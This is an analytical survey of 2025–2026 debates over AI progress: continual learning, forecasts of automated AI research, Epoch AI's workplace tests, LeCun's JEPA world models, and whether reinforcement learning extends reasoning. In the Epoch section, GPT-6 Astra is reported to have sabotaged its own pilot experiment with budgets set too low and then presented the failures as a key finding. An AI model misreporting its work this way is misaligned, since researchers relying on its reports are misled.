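Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning when he appeared on the podcast in November 2025. His deeper complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. He imagined two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever thought the second would probably have the better career, and that models resemble the first. If he is right, a model that updated its weights every night would still learn slowly, because it would get too little from each day's experience.

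Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that agents good enough to hire like employees were about a decade away. He listed memory among their weaknesses, along with clumsy computer use and limited ability to handle anything besides text. He said models have no equivalent of sleep, when a person's brain may distil the day into something lasting. But he thinks models remember too much, and wants to strip out most of their knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that can reason and look things up. He is fairly hopeful about continual learning itself. Transformer reports that he expects a major change to the algorithms and thinks the field is "three or four or five" big papers from a solution.

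Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also said in interviews that models lack continual learning, along with long-term planning and consistency. By inconsistency he means that a model can win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad and then get a much easier problem wrong. More experience would not necessarily fix this, and a bookkeeper with the same fault would be hard to employ even if she never forgot anything.

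### The case that present methods are enough

In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". He explained why in an interview with Patel in February 2026. The earliest GPT models trained on fairly narrow text and generalised badly. Later models, trained on text from across the internet, could attempt tasks that nobody had taught them. Amodei expects broader reinforcement learning to improve generalisation in the same way. On this view, an Excel environment serves mainly as one of thousands of varied exercises, and a model that completes enough of them learns how to approach software it has never seen.

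This is a good answer to Patel's dilemma. He assumed that practising skills before release and learning on the job were alternatives, but practice before release could produce a model that learns well on the job. Whether it does is an empirical question, and Sutskever's example of two students is a reason for doubt, because the student with 10,000 hours of practice also covered an enormous variety of problems.

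Another argument is that a model may not need to change its weights to remember. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about 2 million tokens, or 25 novels, according to Transformer. An employee who reads a novel's worth of messages and documents each week would need about six months to read that much, so in principle a model could have everything its human colleague had read in its context. Having text in context is not the same as learning from it, and Mirtaheri and colleagues found that old attempts made an agent careless about checking the current task. However, a person's memory of six months of email is also far from perfect.

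Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued more bluntly on Patel's podcast in May 2025 that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work if developers collected enough of the right data. The macrophage example is meant to show that collecting the data would cost too much. But the AI systems might eventually collect it themselves. In a comment on Patel's December essay, a reader imagines thousands of copies of a model working as a kind of corporation. When it notices that it keeps failing at some task, it builds practice environments for the task and trains on them. Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours to learn a skill and a model needs 1,000 times as much practice. If 20,000 copies share the work, each needs only 50 hours.

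The scheme would work well for skills that many employers want. The reader concedes that it would fail for something like winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. It would also do little for the freight rule, which applies at only one wholesaler. Patel expects future agents to pool what they learn, but with diminishing returns. The first 1,000 AI consultants would learn a lot from their work, and the next 1,000 would learn less.

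Others think the debate matters less than either side believes. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that specialists find irresistible whether or not they need to solve it. He expected scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that models could transform the world even without continual learning.

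The last argument is that AI can speed up the search for whatever is missing. The same reader suggested that if continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, then a few years from now, models that write nearly all the code and help analyse experiments might cut the remaining 5 to 15 years to between one and three. In December 2025 Patel called a version of this idea "super implausible". Researchers had been looking for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and he didn't see how systems without a child's ability to learn would find it.

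### Patel's change of mind

Eleven months later he thought it was likely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, 2026, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. In July 2025 he had told the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, and early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

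Part of his evidence comes from inside the companies. METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as in the previous year, probably mostly because AI helped with the research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer. METR's finding is the most useful of the three, because the OpenAI figure measures spending and Anthropic has a commercial interest in its estimate.

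Progress in mathematics influenced Patel more. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that models are automating proof but show little sign of being able to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that a model solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either, and that this weakness would matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of settled conjectures is of limited use to them, but an AI company will adopt any change that makes training cheaper or a model better, even if no one knows why it works.

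His example is the transformer, the 2017 neural network design behind nearly all language models. Several of its ingredients were already known, and Sholto Douglas has told Patel how someone could have invented it two years earlier. If breakthroughs often come from combining related ideas and persistently testing the result, models are well suited to finding them. The example calls for caution, though, because it is always easier to see which ideas belonged together after someone has combined them.

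On November 24, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel repeated that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this hurts their productivity. He called the idea that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work "totally wrong" and described GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He now expects models' narrow skill at AI research to lead to the general abilities they lack. He thinks that once models are good enough at this research, they will make as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

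Patel still holds his earlier view of what models lack, but he has changed his mind about whether a system without human-like learning could discover how to build that ability. His position has changed less than his new dates suggest, but the change matters because his December essay treated that discovery as the obstacle.

Patel's new position holds only if researchers, human or artificial, can measure progress towards the missing ability. Responding to the essay, Cindy Wu argues on X that most of the work of making AGI is turning fuzzy concepts into measures that a system can pursue without gaming them. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how accurately a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also suggests testing how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, and calls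 this speed of learning one of the key differences between humans and current AI.

The last measure supports Wu's objection. GPT-6 Astra did extremely well on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, but Patel says it still can't work as his video editor. A game also ends within hours, while learning an editor's job takes months, so anyone trying to improve that kind of learning directly would wait far longer for each result.

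Patel also supports his case with an experiment by Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. It compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in the data came from filtering it and generating synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in any other field. This is encouraging for automated research in general but less so for Patel's hope, since cleaner data can improve a model without giving it a new way to learn.

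### The doubts about a fast takeoff

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on November 27, is a conversation between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI progress will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

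They disagree mainly about what Erdil calls a software-only singularity. In this scenario, computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed, but better AI systems find ways to use them more efficiently, which produces better systems still. For an explosion, the loop has to continue through many orders of magnitude and deliver something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to put a high probability on that.

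Kokotajlo agrees that current systems need too much data to learn, but he expects this limitation and others like it to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research is fully automated, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He expects the systems that follow to learn quickly and flexibly from all sorts of experience. This forecast could be wrong if data stays fixed, as Erdil assumes. Faster research will produce a better learner sooner if researchers can design one using only what is already in a data centre. But if they need records of agents spending months in real jobs, they will still have to wait for the agents to do that work.

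Even Erdil's forecast seems to have moved closer. In 2025 he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu appeared on Patel's podcast in an episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. The title implies a date of about 2055, though it is only a rough guide to his forecast. The episode compared AI to horsepower in the Industrial Revolution, which also depended on changes in farming, transport, law and finance. By this argument, an economy needs more than very clever machines before it can automate most work.

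Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, takes a position between them. He believes that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large experiments, but that this won't make them "dramatically different in nature". Good ideas would then be scarcer than good execution. This would be a problem for Patel's forecast if continual learning needs a new idea, but not if scaling will produce continual learning without one, as Lambert once remarked.

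### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Researchers can check both positions by testing AI on real jobs, and the research group Epoch AI has done so with its own work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argued in February that even elaborate benchmarks are a poor way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs. So Anson Ho, a senior researcher at the group, tried to automate his own job. The AI failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

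*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the group expanded this into a regular test. It uses tasks the staff do routinely, in five categories that include graphic design and planning research. A model has to gather the context it needs and use the necessary tools. Epoch then judges the result by the same list of requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

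| Round | What Epoch tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | One researcher's tasks | The AI failed all of them |
| October 2026 | Six models; Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led | 65% on average for both leaders |
| November 2026 | Six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra |

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that no model in the November round met the employee standard on any task. This result favours Patel, because work that meets 82% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the rest. The two leading models were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks but 17 points apart on Epoch's own work, which suggests that benchmarks don't measure something employers care about.

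The improvement supports Amodei and Douglas. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in a few weeks with the release of a new model that had no chance to learn on the job at Epoch. OpenAI's score did not change. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. This small part of the job has disappeared in the way Douglas predicted.

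Some of the failures are more informative than the averages. In the October round, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean one. This is direct evidence for Patel's view, because examples in the context are supposed to substitute for experience and failed to do so here.

GPT-6 Astra made a different kind of mistake when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budgets so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A researcher new to Epoch ought to catch that mistake, so it supports Hassabis's complaint about consistency more than Patel's about learning on the job.

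In November two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Contractors often know their trade well but not the organisation that has hired them, so the remaining gap between the models and employees may come from what employees learn over months. It may also exist simply because the employee standard is higher. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because it scores finished work and does not follow a model through months of corrections. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. That is a bad sign for any plan in which agents teach themselves, since an agent has to recognise better work to learn from it.

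Freelance work is a useful comparison because a freelancer usually starts with a brief and little knowledge of the employer. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare an agent's work on freelance projects with that of a paid professional. The best agent at the index's launch matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, with a better model and a better harness, the top result was 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The rise supports the view that present methods keep working. But the best agent still failed on more than four-fifths of the projects, and because these demand little knowledge of a particular employer, a lack of learning on the job cannot be the main explanation.

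### Whether continual learning was solved in 2026

Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, that has not happened. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, to see whether they learn from their mistakes. It found "little evidence" that they do. Stronger models have come out since, but Patel still considered basic learning abilities missing in late November, and Kokotajlo, who expects very fast progress, spoke of flexible learning from experience as still to come.

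Douglas's prediction is loosely worded, and a programmer whose assistant keeps good notes might already be satisfied. Products such as Cursor's coding model also learn from their users every few hours, though everyone gets the same updated model. Patel's forecast from December 2025 has been more accurate. He expected developers to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would count as progress, but he thought the human-level version would take another 5 to 10 years.

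Douglas also predicted that robotics would "start working much, much faster than people expect". Erdil's forecast for 2027 includes robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed, which suggests he does not think they can do so yet. Amodei's claim that continual learning is easier than it looks is more modest, and one year without a solution is weak evidence against it.

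## The case for learning a model of the physical world from sensory data

Yann LeCun thinks language models have a more basic fault than their failure to learn on the job, and he sees the slow progress of robots as a sign of it. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, in Paris. He argues that intelligence depends on predicting what will happen in the physical world, and that text contains too little of the knowledge this requires. He thinks a machine should get most of that knowledge by watching and only a small part by trial and error.

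### What text leaves out

LeCun argued at Davos in January 2026 that language models succeed because "language is easy". He pointed out that AI systems can pass the bar exam and write code, yet nobody has a household robot or a car that can drive itself everywhere (Fortune, 2026). Language is easier for a machine partly because writers have already selected the details that matter. Someone who writes that a glass fell off a table, for example, leaves out the reflections and the dust. A language model also chooses each token from a fixed list, so it can give every option a probability, whereas nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) adds that sensor data is noisy and often unpredictable, so generative methods work much worse on it than on text.

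LeCun's other argument is that the senses supply a lot of data. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he says a four-year-old has seen as much data as the biggest language model. A rough calculation supports him. A child awake for 12 hours a day has lived through about 63 million waking seconds by age four, which comes to 63 terabytes if the eyes pass on one megabyte per second. Olmo 3, which is not among the largest models, was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 22 terabytes at four bytes each.

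The number of bytes is a poor measure of what a learner can use, though, because each moment of vision is nearly identical to the one before. LeCun says that blind children learn through touch instead. Touch probably delivers far less data than sight, yet blind children grow up as intelligent as anyone else, so the kind of data may matter more than the amount. That would still be a reason not to rely on text alone, but many leading models now also train on images and sound.

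### Where LeCun and Sutton part

LeCun has long compared learning to a cake, in which prediction from observation is the cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. Sutton would instead make reinforcement learning the main part of learning and prediction from observation a small addition.

Sutton and LeCun both want agents to have a world model, but they differ over how agents should learn it and how their goals should be set. Sutton's agent would learn to predict the results of behaviour it has tried, and a reward would define what was worth doing. LeCun's would learn mainly from recordings of the world. Somebody would then specify a desired state, and the agent would search for actions that lead to it, without needing a reward.

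Video shows what happens next, so Sutton's complaint that language models don't learn what will happen doesn't apply to it. But watching can't always show what causes what. A model trained on street scenes may learn that open umbrellas go with wet pavements. One way to learn that umbrellas don't cause rain is to open one on a dry day. LeCun's systems therefore need some data about actions. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a paper LeCun co-wrote at Meta, gives a practical reason to keep that part small: robots have produced little data, while the internet holds an enormous amount of video.

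### Predicting a description instead of a picture

In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding, or encoding, is a list of numbers that a neural network produces to describe an input. V-JEPA 2, the main large example, learns from video.

1. The developers take a clip, perhaps of a hand reaching for a cup, and hide parts of it.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible parts into an encoding. A second copy of the encoder does the same for the whole clip.
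3. Another network, the predictor, receives the encoding of the visible parts and the positions of the hidden ones. It predicts how the copy has encoded the hidden parts.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the error:

error = distance between the predicted encoding and the actual encoding

If the encoder produced the same numbers for every clip, the predictor would always be right and the error would be zero, but the encodings would be useless. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2 avoids it by never training the copy of the encoder directly. The copy's weights are a slow-moving average of the encoder's past weights, so the target can't change immediately to match the prediction.

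Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, point out that researchers have only a limited theoretical understanding of why this works. They train a single encoder and add an explicit penalty:

total error = prediction error + 0.1 × penalty for badly spread encodings

The penalty depends on how closely the values in a batch of encodings follow a bell curve along each of 1,024 random directions. Identical encodings would all fall at one point and incur a large penalty. The resulting model has only 15 million weights and takes a few hours to train on one graphics chip.

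A model that can fill in hidden parts of a video still can't predict what a robot's movements would do. To add this ability, the V-JEPA 2 team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on recordings of a robot arm. The predictor uses the encoding of the current frame and an action to predict the encoding of the next frame.

The robot can then plan by encoding a picture of the goal, such as the cup in its gripper, and looking for the action whose predicted result is closest to that encoding. Suppose an encoding had only two numbers and the goal was (5, 2).

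| Candidate action | Predicted encoding | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Move left | (1, 2) | 4 |
| Move right | (4, 2) | 1 |
| Move up | (3, 5) | 5 |

The robot would move right, look through its camera again and make a new plan. In practice V-JEPA 2 tries 800 candidates, generates more that resemble the best ones, and does this ten times before the robot moves.

A system that generates video could plan in the same way by generating video of each action's result, but it would have to predict the position of every blade of grass in a field, which it can't know and the planner doesn't need. JEPA can leave such details out of the encoding. It may also leave out something the robot needs, because the prediction error doesn't give more weight to the rim of a cup than to a blade of grass. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, note that a JEPA can favour irrelevant features merely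 because they persist from one frame to the next.

The standard predictor also has difficulty with uncertainty because it gives a single answer. A cup near the edge of a table may stay or fall, but the prediction might lie uselessly between the two. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a variant that predicts a range of outcomes, but researchers have tested it only in theory and on toy problems.

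### What the robots managed

Meta trained V-JEPA 2's encoder, which has about a billion weights, on more than a million hours of internet video. The model's training also used less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings, which included failures and had no labels showing which attempts had succeeded. Assran and colleagues then used the model to control arms of the same type in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data.

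The researchers also tested two competing models, Cosmos and Octo, in one of the laboratories. Cosmos generates video of the predicted result of each action, and Octo imitates recorded robot movements. Each figure below comes from ten trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Cosmos | Octo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% | 0% |
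| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 0% | 10% |

These are impressive results for a robot in an unfamiliar room, but it had help. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. The robot did better at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, even though the longer task includes a grasp, so the trials can't have been equally hard.

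Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many candidates, making it about 150 times faster per candidate. This is good evidence that encodings make planning computationally practical. It is weaker evidence that generated video can't guide a robot. Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and Cosmos may have missed good actions because it evaluated so few candidates.

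*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that V-JEPA 2's encodings had left out much of the useful fine detail about where things were. The researchers changed the training so that the model also had to predict the encodings of the visible parts of each clip, used far more images and doubled the size of the encoder. The model's error in judging depth roughly halved. With the same planning method, the robot grasped a cup in seven trials out of ten instead of six, and in eight when it planned further ahead. These gains are too small to prove much, and pick-and-place stayed at eight out of ten. Most of the remaining failures happened because the gripper closed too soon or loosened on the way.

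More recent work suggests that action should play a larger role than LeCun gives it. In October 2026 Fu and colleagues trained an encoder, a predictor and a component that proposes actions together, so the recorded actions helped determine what the encodings kept. Across ten simulated tasks, their system reached its goal 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel. On goals 100 steps away it averaged 46.2% across four tasks, up from 10.9%, but plans of that length still fail more often than they succeed. Part of the gain probably comes from searching among sensible proposals instead of random ones. The system also learned from fixed recordings without any reward, unlike the agents Sutton has in mind. But the results fit his view that an agent learns what to notice partly from what it can do.

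None of these robots learns while it works. Their models' weights stay fixed during planning, so a robot that closes its gripper too soon today is just as likely to do so tomorrow. Patel could make the same complaint about them as about his transcript tools. LeCun's argument is mainly about what a machine should learn before it starts a job, and a developer could accept it without solving continual learning.

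His company, AMI Labs, does not appear to have published results from a system of its own, and the JEPA results above come from Meta and university researchers. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 and now leads AMI Labs' work on world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The encyclopedia entry *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* says the company doesn't expect to have a product to sell for around five years.

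### Practice inside a predicted world

Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 combines LeCun's emphasis on learning by watching with Sutton's emphasis on learning from reward. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, including their mouse and keyboard actions, and never let it practise in the game. They wanted it to mine a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions.

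Dreamer 4 first learned to predict what the screen would show after each action. It then learned to imitate the recorded players and to predict when they would complete tasks that earned a reward. Finally, it practised inside its own predictions. The agent chose an action, the world model generated the result, the reward predictor scored it, and training favoured actions that turned out better than expected.

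The finished agent played 1,000 hour-long games and found a diamond in 0.7% of them, or about seven. It made an iron pickaxe, a late step towards a diamond, in 29% of games. An agent that started from Google's Gemma 3, a model trained on text and images, and learned only by imitation made one in 11%. Imagined practice helped most with the hardest steps.

An earlier version, Dreamer 3, learned by playing Minecraft. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every Dreamer 3 agent discovered diamonds within 100 million steps, with no human examples. The two results use different measures, so they don't show which method is better. Hafner and colleagues trained the later version on recordings because a partly trained robot can't safely practise for that many steps in a real setting such as a kitchen.

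Their best evidence for LeCun's view comes from a separate experiment, in which they trained the world model on all the video but included the players' actions for only 100 hours of it. This gave 85% of the benefit of including every action on one measure of image accuracy, and the full benefit on another. The model also predicted the effects of actions fairly well in regions of the game for which it had video but no actions. At least in Minecraft, a world model can apparently learn mostly from video without actions.

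Although Dreamer 4 supports LeCun's case for learning a world model, it is the kind of system he thinks is wrong for the physical world. It predicts compressed encodings, but they must keep enough detail to redraw the screen. It also runs in real time on a single chip, which weakens the argument that generating pictures takes too much computation. However, a game made of blocks is much easier to model than a kitchen, and even in the game the model's memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds.

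DeepMind's Genie models generate many worlds that a user can explore. DeepMind has let an agent called SIMA pursue goals in Genie 3 worlds, but that is a weaker test than training an agent there and then measuring what it can do elsewhere. Hafner and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models of this kind still struggled with the precise physics of objects, which limited their value for training. Genie 3 also accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button, so an agent could not practise using its hands.

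In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced a successor on October 27 with more advanced physics, natural human motion and sound. Three weeks later, Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available* that subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use it. Better physics should make it a better training ground, but a robot can still learn the wrong things from a world that looks convincing. If wet cups never slip in the generated kitchen, a robot that trains there won't learn to grip them tightly.

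### Cars, household robots and cats

In July 2026 the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson said that AI had already passed AGI in the common-sense meaning. LeCun (2026) replied on X on July 4 that "the G in AGI is nonsense." He said there were still no cars that could drive themselves in all conditions, let alone learn to drive in a few hours like a teenager, no household robots that could do what a ten-year-old does when first asked, and no robots nearly as smart as a house cat.

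The teenager is LeCun's best example because it concerns learning. A company might get a car to drive everywhere by collecting enough recordings, but the car still wouldn't have learned as a person does. The teenager has already spent 16 years seeing and moving, which fits LeCun's theory that driving comes quickly to someone who already knows how the world behaves. But his own systems don't yet support this theory. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 70,000 hours. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than 14 times as many hours of video, and it still failed to grasp a box in most attempts.

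Wilson's side can reply that physical skill is a separate ability. Both the *Levels of AGI* framework and the Hendrycks definition leave it out. A woman who becomes paralysed doesn't lose her general intelligence, and a cat's agility doesn't enable it to do intellectual work such as writing a contract. Robots may also fail because of poor hands and weak batteries rather than a lack of intelligence.

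LeCun's best answer is that the paralysed woman still understands the physical world. She can tell two movers how to get a sofa through a doorway and warn them that it will hit the lamp. He thinks machines lack this understanding and that people overlook the gap because the machines are fluent. He told an audience in April that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Poor hardware also doesn't fully explain the robot's failures. People steered the same type of arm by remote control to record V-JEPA 2's training data, and the later model's failures were largely errors in when to open or close the gripper.

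This answer is persuasive, but it means that AGI requires physical understanding rather than a body. A system could then show that understanding without a robot, for example by talking a novice through repairing a bicycle. If a language model could do this reliably with bicycles it had never encountered, the absence of household robots would be weak evidence against its intelligence. Their absence would matter more under the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because builders and carers can't do their jobs just by giving advice.

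LeCun's objection to the word "general" in AGI also weakens his reply to Wilson. He prefers the term "advanced machine intelligence" because he considers human intelligence specialised, a view that also underlies Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. If people aren't general either, a machine doesn't need a cat's abilities to be as intelligent as a person. His examples show that machines lack important skills, but Wilson could accept that and still use the term AGI.

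It is also unclear how far physical understanding would take a machine towards general intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in the Chinese-language article *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) that researchers don't know what a world model should contain, or whether an internal representation of physical reality would produce intelligence that generalises. LeCun expects the approach to extend well beyond objects on a table, and AMI Labs has explored uses in manufacturing and medicine. But the wholesaler's freight rule exists only because people agreed on it, so a machine couldn't learn it by watching cups fall. An assistant would learn of its mistake from the customer's complaint about paying twice, probably as text.

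## Whether reinforcement learning takes reasoning models beyond their human data

Silver, Sutton and LeCun all doubt that a system built on human text can get far past what people already know. Reasoning models are a good test of this because they are trained first on human text and then by trial and error. If they learn things through trial and error that they did not learn from the text, they already learn from experience in an important sense, at least before release. But if they only become more reliable at what they had learned from the text, the advocates of experience are right that something is missing.

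An ordinary test score can't show whether reinforcement learning has taught a model to solve new problems. If the score doubles, the model may only have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

### Counting attempts

Researchers try to separate these possibilities with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt has the same probability p of success, then:

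pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test, and reinforcement learning raises that chance to 60% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 15 times as high as the base model. The base model matches it at 35 attempts, and at 256 it solves nearly every problem while the trained model still solves only half. Few users would want the base model, because they would have to pick the right answer out of hundreds. But its score at 256 attempts suggests that the model already had the ability before training, and that training made it more reliable on some problems but left it unable to solve others.

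### The case that practice only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models with 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

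Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could solve almost every 2024 AIME problem that the trained model could. The base model also assigned quite a high probability to the text of the trained model's answers, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

By contrast, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that it learned from the stronger model's worked solutions, did better than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher can give a model new ways of reasoning and that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, could not. However, DeepSeek-R1 was itself the product of reinforcement learning on a much larger base model, which weakens the contrast. The small model clearly had room to learn more, but we can't tell from the comparison where its teacher's knowledge came from.

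### Lucky guesses and longer training

One objection is that pass@k rewards luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions in a set of school-level word problems, and for five of the six clear cases on the AIME. The base models also caught up in programming, where guesswork is very unlikely to produce a program that passes every software test. Luck probably explains some of the base models' lead in mathematics after many attempts, but the AIME check covered too few problems to say how much. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that studies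 which grade the reasoning as well as the answer have found more favorable results for reinforcement learning.

Another objection is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model can't solve even with extensive sampling. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, says the broader argument depends on unfamiliar tasks as well as training time.

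Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested a later version of the ProRL model along with 19 others. Reasoning models work under a limit on tokens, and an answer that runs past the limit scores zero. Yang therefore split each model's improvement into three parts:

improvement = finishing + reliability + reach

Finishing is the gain from answering before the tokens run out. Reliability is the gain from being right more often when the model does finish. Reach is the trained model's score on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the base model's score on problems where the trained model finished all eight and got every one wrong.

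Reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems, and it was hardly higher for models trained for more steps. At the ProRL model's own token limit, its entire gain on physics came from finishing answers within that limit. Its reach rises to 6.7 points under a more generous count, which treats a problem as unsolved by the base model even if that model only ran out of tokens.

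Yang also looked for the step that made the difference when a trained model was right more often than its base model. In 26 cases with an identifiable step, the base model had written the same step in other attempts. In 17 of those cases, it had written the step in an answer that was wrong because it failed to follow through. This suggests that the base model already had the method and needed training to apply it reliably.

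Yang's results are the best evidence that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens abilities a model already has. They are much stronger than some other results people cite. *What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, calls a similar finding "decisive" after a test on 30 problems. But Yang's models have at most 32 billion weights, and all of them had learned to reason at length before the reinforcement learning began. Their developers had also covered contest mathematics heavily already, so the results provide little evidence about the unfamiliar tasks that ProRL's supporters rely on.

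### When practice reaches further

Knowing everything a model learned before makes it easier to tell whether it has learned something new. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Nishil Patel and Saxe, 2026) therefore uses a small model trained from scratch on a puzzle with strings of letters. The model must shrink a string to a single target letter using only permitted replacements, such as turning "ae" into "c" or "bc" into "a". It was first trained only on single replacements. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for well-formed answers that ended on the right letter, whether or not the intermediate steps were valid.

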